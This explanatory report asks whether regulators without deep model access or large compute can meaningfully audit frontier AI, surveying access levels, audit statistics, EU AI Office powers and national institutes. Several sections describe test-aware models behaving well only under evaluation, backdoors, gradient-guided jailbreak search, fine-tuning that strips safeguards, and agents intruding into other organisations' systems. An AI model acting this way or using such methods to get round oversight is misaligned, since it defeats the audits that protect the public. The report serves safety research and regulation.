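# Can regulators without model access or large compute budgets meaningfully audit frontier AI?

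## What it means to audit a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, answer questions, produce computer code and, increasingly, operate other software for its user. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and usually keep their inner workings private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier only while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best.

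The abilities that make frontier AI models useful can also do harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Developers test their own models for such dangers and publish results, but they also earn money by selling the models they judge to be safe, which is why there is interest in an independent check. Whether a regulator with little computing power and no more access to the model than a paying customer can provide one depends first on what there is to check and what would count as checking it.

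### Audits, evaluations and who carries them out

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, models or practices against a stated question or standard, and it often includes evaluations. For example, an evaluation might find that a model answers 70% of a set of hard virology questions correctly. An outside auditor could then compare that score with the developer's published promise to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%, and check whether the developer kept that promise. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for the narrower job of confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing used in training.

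Developers examine their own models first and most closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts these internal reviews as audits in its glossary. Under the stricter definition above, an internal review is material for an auditor to check, not an audit itself.

Private auditors, whether companies or non-profits, usually work by agreement with the developer, and the agreement can be narrow. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

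AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Unlike regulators, they often have no legal authority over developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. The group recommends that governments concentrate on standards and enforcement and leave most auditing to private organisations, which can pay specialists more and grow faster. Several of its members work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, so they may have an interest in the recommendation.

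These bodies differ greatly in how much they can see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts a developer's internal team, which may have access to the whole model and its training process, with outside researchers, who often can only send questions to the finished product. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the external regulator as the standard example of an investigator who has only a system's inputs and outputs and needs the developer's cooperation to see more.

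### What an auditor may see

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function computed in many layers. Each layer combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the results. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input, so they change with every question. A language model finally produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software picks which piece to output.

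The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set them out for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. That is enough to test whether a model that scores job applicants gives men higher scores than women on average, because the auditor mainly needs a lot of outputs. When Goyal and colleagues simulated such audits on small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), access to the model's internals reduced the error of the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own analysis model was large enough to use them.

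Grey-box access adds some internals, such as output probabilities or some activations. An auditor could then check whether the activations behind a reply resemble those behind known lies. This is an example of interpretability, a family of methods that explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. One of the simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as lying, from a model's activations or outputs. Goyal and colleagues built probes for four openly available language models. They started with replies labelled "honest" or "lie". A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. They ran the replies through the model again, recorded the activations, trained a small network to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on statements it had not been trained on.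 A probe learns only what its examples contain, and these probes did much worse on other kinds of lie.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. A gradient shows how the output would shift if one of the model's internal numbers changed slightly, and fine-tuning is further training on chosen data. The auditor can then test whether the model has a dangerous skill that its ordinary answers do not reveal but a little more training would bring out.

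Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data, logs, internal test results and staff, but not the model itself. An auditor might ask whether the developer ran its published safety tests on the version it released or on an earlier one. Dated test logs might settle that, but querying the model would not. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources that include board minutes, records of computing use, approval emails and interviews with the people who run each process.

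Researchers define these terms differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues include a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer, in black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" to mean having a deployed system's logs and settings but none of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what the auditor had access to.

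### Four objects of an audit

Suppose an auditor asks a model how to make a pathogen spread more easily and gets a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but be trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the request before the model processed it. A single refusal doesn't show which. The developer may also have announced that its own tests found no serious biological risk, and the refusal is almost no evidence of whether it ran those tests properly. The auditor therefore has four things to check: the model's knowledge, its tendency to decline, the filter, and the developer's testing.

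A model's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them under given conditions. To measure them, an auditor needs to test the model without its safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to perform. Charnock and colleagues list forms of access a developer can offer, including a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, and a way to switch off the filters. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model has the capability, while repeated failures may show only that these testers did not find a way to elicit it.

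A model's tendencies, which researchers often call propensities, concern what it does when it could do something else. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define them as "the tendencies of models to exhibit particular behaviours" and measure them separately from capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this by giving a model a choice of tools, some of them harmful, and recording which one it uses. The test is designed to limit the effect of the model's skill on the result as far as possible. It also puts the model under pressure to take a shortcut, because heavily safety-trained models rarely pick the harmful tool in a neutral setting. The measured tendency therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and an auditor has to justify the choice of situation.

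Safeguards are protective measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. To test them, the auditor tries to get past them in the product as the public receives it, with every safeguard switched on. A version with safeguards removed suits a capability test but can't be used for this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting past safeguards has become harder, but that users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

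Checking a developer's claims about its own practices requires finding out what people in the company have done and can do, such as whether they tested the model before deciding to release it and who can copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues insist that audits cover these practices because even a model used only inside the company can cause harm. They identify completeness as the hardest problem, since an auditor can confirm every document it is given and still miss a training run that nobody mentioned.

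### When a pass is meaningful

For any of these objects, an audit is meaningful if a pass is much less likely when the model is unsafe than when it is safe. ("Unsafe" here means failing on the particular question, so it can also describe a false claim by the developer.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed:

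P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(unsafe) without a bar is the prior, the probability before the audit.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, so the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 10%. An audit passes 95% of the 900 safe models, which is 855. If it also passes 60% of the unsafe ones, then 60 of the 915 models that pass are unsafe, or about 6.6%. If it passes only 10% of the unsafe ones, the share falls to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%. An audit that passed 95% of both groups would leave the figure at 10%, however much work went into it.

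Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how much more harm comes from releasing an unsafe model than from needlessly delaying a safe one. Kaur derives the threshold from this comparison. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 50 times as harmful, it should accept a risk of up to about 2%, and only the stricter of the two audits above meets that limit. At 100 times, the limit drops to just under 1%, and neither audit meets it.

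The 60% in the example is close to a figure Kaur calculates for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing none across all 520. For a model that fails on one prompt in 100 the chance is 0.5%, and for one in 10,000 it is 95%. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence against a common fault but almost none against a rare one. Bringing the 59% below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. These figures assume the prompts are independent, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates, so the real chances of missing a fault are somewhat higher.

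More tests help only if an unsafe model behaves in the tests as it would in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives the example of a model with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims it should not have. If a misaligned model would misbehave on 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this reasoning naive because it assumes a fixed rate of misbehaviour. A misaligned model that recognised every test and behaved well would be as certain to pass as an aligned one, so the probability would still be 50%.

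An auditor can estimate how often unsafe models pass by running the audit on a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell whether a published pass came from an audit like the 60% one or the 10% one.

The number can also differ between the four objects for the same regulator, which may be able to audit some of them meaningfully but not others. A few hundred queries from an ordinary account will reveal a filter that fails once in a hundred attempts. To check a claim about who approved a release, the regulator needs documents and staff who must answer its questions, but hardly any computing. There is far more disagreement about whether outside testing can make a model unlikely to pass if it has a concealed capability,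 or a harmful tendency that appears only in rare circumstances.

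## What powers, staff, computing and model access regulators have

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over frontier models but a small staff to use them. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute employs more technical specialists than the EU's AI safety unit has staff, and it has tested several models before their release, but no law requires developers to give it access. Many other governments seem to have neither the legal powers nor the staff. Their access to new models, and at times the EU's, has depended on what developers chose to offer and, for a few weeks in 2026, on what the US government allowed.

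### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for developers of general-purpose models and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Until 2 August 2026, the office could only deal with developers informally. Since then it has had powers that escalate in steps, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

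Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information, such as technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. This is a form of outside-the-box access. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. It can do this if the documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of experts that advises the Commission, raises an alert about a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it order the developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before using Article 92 or 93, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any promises the developer offers about a systemic risk legally binding.

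Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The fines also apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers and to refused model access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that keeps the office from finding out whether it broke the rules therefore still risks a fine.

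The Act mentions access through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code, but it left open how deep an evaluation could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is more specific. Article 2 lists API access, internal access, source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It also lists access to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, which appears to cover reading and changing activations. The Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". On paper, the AI Office can therefore get white-box access to any general-purpose model it has grounds to evaluate.

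The Commission can only demand access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and it must specify in its decision what it wants, on what conditions and by when. It would probably struggle to justify demanding model weights just to check whether a filter blocks certain requests. The list doesn't mention interviews with staff, although the office can ask about internal testing and safeguards in a structured dialogue.

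Developers also may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation, which would presumably rule out a very low cap on queries. The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of what the Commission's evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. With those logs, a developer could read the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

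Lawyers disagree about how early these powers apply to a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a power to evaluate models before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers read the Act's research exemption as exempting a developer's own testing from these powers. If they are right, the office can use its strongest powers only after the point when an audit could prevent the most harm.

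### Staff and computing in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The figures come from a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of 36 for the unit that wields the new powers. The two counts of the unit may refer to different dates or leave out different posts.

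The office has found it hard to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It probably missed that target, since Virkkunen later put the number of staff at "more than 140", not 160. Recent job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. At least two people left the office for the UK institute in 2025.

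At that time the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, who was meant to oversee the evaluation of models. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The office has since filled that post, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Estimates of the staff needed are well above the current number. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the real gap is somewhat smaller because other parts of the office also help supervise these models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. Christoph also expected the Digital Omnibus,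 a package of amendments to the Act that was still under negotiation in May 2026, to give the office more work, including supervising AI products whose developer also built the underlying model.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to make up some of the difference. The implementing regulation allows it to keep a standing list of them or to appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or personnel, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Private evaluators usually get to know frontier models by working under contract with their developers, so the people with the most relevant experience may be the ones whose independence is hardest to establish. Christoph already considers the pool of qualified evaluators thinner than the unit itself.

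Neither Virkkunen's reply nor Transformer's comparison of budgets gives a figure for the office's computing power. Under the regulation, the Commission can work around a shortage by demanding access to the infrastructure that hosts a model and setting minimum requirements for speed and throughput. The developer's machines would then run the model while the evaluators send it tasks. Article 2 doesn't specify who pays, and it doesn't guarantee computing for the evaluators' own tools, such as the analysis models used in bias audits.

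### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a second and then fine the developer for not answering that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

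Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. These safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with several. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, so Cornelißen's count of more than 30 providers for the first requests is not a count of safety investigations.

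In September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Both had received one by mid-October, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises but could not confirm. The requests followed two incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered some documents before the formal requests, but the AI Office did not think they were enough.

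The publicly known requests are about what companies do, which is the part of an audit that needs the least computing. A staff of about 40 can read test logs and security policies, compare them with the developer's published commitments, and ask for more where something is missing. They still depend on the developer to hand over everything relevant. None of these requests is for access to a model under Article 92, so it is too early to say how the office would use model weights. The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, offers some guidance. It opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, and Christoph notes that it had a larger staff for that work.

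### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It told Transformer that it employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. By April 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. It started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer gives for the AI Office. Neither sum is an annual budget, so they don't show current spending. AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Neither account gives a figure for its computing power.

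AISI gets access because developers agree to it, and it cannot compel them to answer its questions. The Decoder attributes their agreement to the tests the institute has run and the researchers it has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April 2026, AISI had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models that had not yet launched. The AI Office, which was then due to gain more legal authority, had tested none of those three, as far as is known.

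Its staff also have to keep rebuilding their tests. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a later version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Once a model completes every test in a set, the set can't measure how much more the model can do. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. If a regulator bought or borrowed a set of tests and didn't update it, the tests would probably be out of date within a year.

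The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also relies largely on cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company has promised its government partners, including CAISI, early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff will work beside the government's evaluators, and it will provide "a significant compute allocation", though it gives no amount. This would ease a shortage of computing, but the evaluators would depend for both access and equipment on the company whose model they are testing.

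### Other national authorities

Within the EU, national authorities have little role in overseeing frontier developers, since the AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission. Christoph sees an advantage in this, because the EU left enforcement of its data protection law to national authorities in 27 countries, and differences in their resources and practice have slowed enforcement. Some governments have still set up their own bodies. France founded INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety, in early 2025, and Spain has AESIA, which monitors the safe use of AI. Neither body can use Articles 91 to 93 to make a frontier developer give it access to a model.

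It is harder to say how many other countries have a testing body, their own AI computing or a legal power to demand access. No lower-income country appears in the public accounts of who tested Mythos or negotiated over it. The public bodies named are American, British, German or part of the EU, although Anthropic has not identified most of the organisations it gave access to. A government with no testing institute and no law like the AI Act has the same access as any customer, through an ordinary account and the developer's published reports. If a model is not on general sale, the government has only the reports.

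### Who could test Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so the company restricted it to partners that could use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners were 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. By June there were roughly 200 partners, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

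The week after the announcement, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reports some improvement on short hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI could not say with certainty whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

European authorities had much less information about the model. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about it, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had no binding claim because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. The Decoder adds that under the Commission's guidelines internal use can also count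 as placing a model on the market, for example if it is essential to a service offered in the EU. Under either reading, the AI Office could not yet compel anyone in April.

The Commission kept asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, but the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that discussions had not produced it, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The following week OpenAI wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model of its own with similar abilities, and said it had begun contacting member states. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, presented the offer as a way to help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. The offer also gave OpenAI a chance to look more cooperative than Anthropic. At the end of May, Commission officials were due to travel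 to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered access to ENISA.

The US government intervened before ENISA could use the offer. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later the government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive that gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos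 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government has not published the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Some early partners, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Before launch, the US government, AISI and several private testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on those safeguards, and nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had said when it released the model that this result did not rule out narrower bypasses. The company maintained that Amazon's method exposed only routine defensive work that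 weaker models could also do. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them and, by Anthropic's account, judged both versions extraordinarily strong. The US government thus had extensive test results and still stopped the model over a single report. Anthropic considered the process neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

The Commission responded within two days (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). ENISA was still waiting for access on 1 July, when the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation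 "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), the EU got access three months after Mythos 5 was released to selected partners. That was about five months after AISI published its test of the earlier version.

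By September the AI Office could have demanded access, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The new powers may have helped persuade the company, though no public evidence shows how much. They might not have worked against the June order. If that order had still been in force in August, a demand from the AI Office might have forced Anthropic to break either European or American law.

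The table sets the AI Office beside four other authorities. A dash means that the accounts cited above give no figure.

| Authority | Powers over frontier developers | People | Computing | Known access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access, including weights; can order a recall and, through the Commission, impose fines | More than 140; about 40 in the safety unit | No amount given; can demand use of the developer's infrastructure | Documents; formal information requests since August 2026 |
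| ENISA (EU cybersecurity agency) | None of its own under Articles 91 to 93 | — | — | GPT-6 Astra and, by September 2026, Mythos 5, both with the developers' agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | About 250 in August 2025; more than 100 technical staff by April 2026 | — | At least 16 models by April 2026, three of them before launch |
| US CAISI | Relies on cooperation; its parent department can impose export controls | — | Anthropic has promised an unspecified amount | Fable 5's safeguards; a promise of early access to later Anthropic models |
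| Germany's BSI | None of its own under Articles 91 to 93 | — | — | Talks about Mythos Preview in April 2026, but no testing |

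## The view that an audit without deep access proves little

Some researchers hold that an auditor who can only question a frontier model cannot learn enough to call it safe, however many questions the auditor asks. The argument goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, written when all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had only this black-box access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and has since developed the argument further. Charnock and colleagues, a group that includes Casper, updated it in January 2026. By then some outside evaluators could read a model's chain of thought, but they still rarely saw its internals and usually had only days to test it.

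If the view is right, a regulator with an ordinary account can find faults in a model but has no good grounds for clearing it. Casper and colleagues think a weak audit can do harm, because it may give regulators and the public false confidence and keep them from looking further. They also warn that early auditing practices can become rules. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

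### Why a clean result can mislead

The argument begins with the number of possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens, so testers can try only a tiny share and have to guess which ones matter. This makes rare failures hard to find, although a random sample of a few thousand typical prompts still gives a good estimate of an average, no matter how many prompts exist.

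Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with that model, gives the example of a model that adds a security flaw about once in every million requests for code. For one of its own sets of tests, Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts on each model. An auditor who made that many coding requests would have about a 5% chance of seeing the flaw even once, and would need about 3 million requests to raise the chance to 95%. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is even harder to find because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it.

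Testers who ask about the right danger may still not get an answer the model is capable of giving. Safety training can suppress knowledge without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, therefore has rules on how hard developers must try to bring out a model's capabilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The measures it lists include better tools, more computing time for each answer, and fine-tuning. An outsider with an ordinary account can improve the prompts and tools but often can't fine-tune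 the model, while a criminal who had stolen the weights could.

An outsider also can't tell why a model behaved well. Apollo Research, in its summary of Casper and colleagues, says that good behaviour alone gives less assurance than knowing that the reasons behind it are good too. Those reasons affect what the model will do in situations nobody tested. When Apollo tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model engaged in strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models on some tasks, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests. Asking the model helps little, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match their actual reasoning. An auditor can learn more from the chain of thought, but developers don't always share it. Even Anthropic generally can't see the chain of thought of other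 companies' models, so it doesn't know how much test recognition affects its comparisons with them.

Finally, an auditor can't confirm most of what a developer says about its own work from the model's outputs. Querying the released model doesn't reveal what the training data contained or how the company responded to worrying results. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR could not confirm this without the internal results. A developer might also report only tests run with the safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if users got past them. Full test reports and transcripts would show an auditor which version the developer tested and how thoroughly.

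### What an auditor can learn from the internals

Output probabilities spare an auditor much of the sampling. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose a harmful answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5. The model gives that answer one time in 1,000. An auditor who saw only outputs would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but an auditor who had the token probabilities could calculate the rate from a single run. That rate covers only the exact wording, so it is a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer. Access to token probabilities may be the most useful extra access for a regulator short of computing power, since Charnock and colleagues expect it to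 give statistically firmer results from fewer samples.

An auditor with access to gradients can search for failures systematically. For a model that classifies images, the gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to make a mistake more likely. Text is harder because a token can't be changed slightly, only swapped for another. One common method adds a string of arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each possible swap in that string would raise the probability of a harmful answer. The auditor runs the model on the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person testing by hand would almost never think of them.

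Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as indirect versions of this search. Some estimate the gradient from many outputs. In others, researchers develop the attack on an openly available model and then try it on the closed one, which worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. An outsider can therefore sometimes get part of the benefit of white-box access without having it. If the transferred attack fails, though, the auditor doesn't know whether the closed model is robust or just different from the open one.

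An auditor who can change a model's activations can push its internal state towards a failure without having to find a prompt that does so. Some failures are easier to find this way because the model represents ideas more abstractly inside than in text. If the model still behaves well, the auditor can be more confident in it than if it had only withstood hostile prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no real prompt that would put the model in that state.

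An auditor can test for hidden capability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task, and then measuring its score again. If the score rises much more than so few examples could explain, the model probably had the skill already. To check, the auditor can give the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. Fine-tuning on chosen data needs only an interface for submitting the data, and OpenAI has offered customers one for GPT-3.5. With deeper access, the auditor can also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and so design the training around a particular hidden behaviour.

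Probes can provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues discuss an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to a user's politics. From outside, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. A successful probe is weaker evidence of pandering, because it shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it.

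Steering tests whether a model's behaviour depends on a particular internal signal. The auditor runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they look like a test, and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, which the auditor can add or remove while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When it suppressed the internal signs that the models recognised a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) therefore recommends that outside evaluators get the same controls whenever a developer uses them in its own tests.

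Researchers can also trace an answer to internal features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and the auditor examines which of them contributed to the answer. Anthropic compared the features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of training, in what it believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. It was concerned that models might develop subtle forms of misalignment that behavioural tests miss. Holders of this view consider the audit an important precedent because the company with the best access to the model did not want to rely on its outputs alone.

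### How much access, information and time

Outside evaluators rarely get to use these techniques on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues describe grey- and white-box access as highly limited, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) says that different safety questions call for different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues found no case by January 2026 in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. In experiments on open models, however, such methods had exposed harmful behaviours that testing from outside the model missed.

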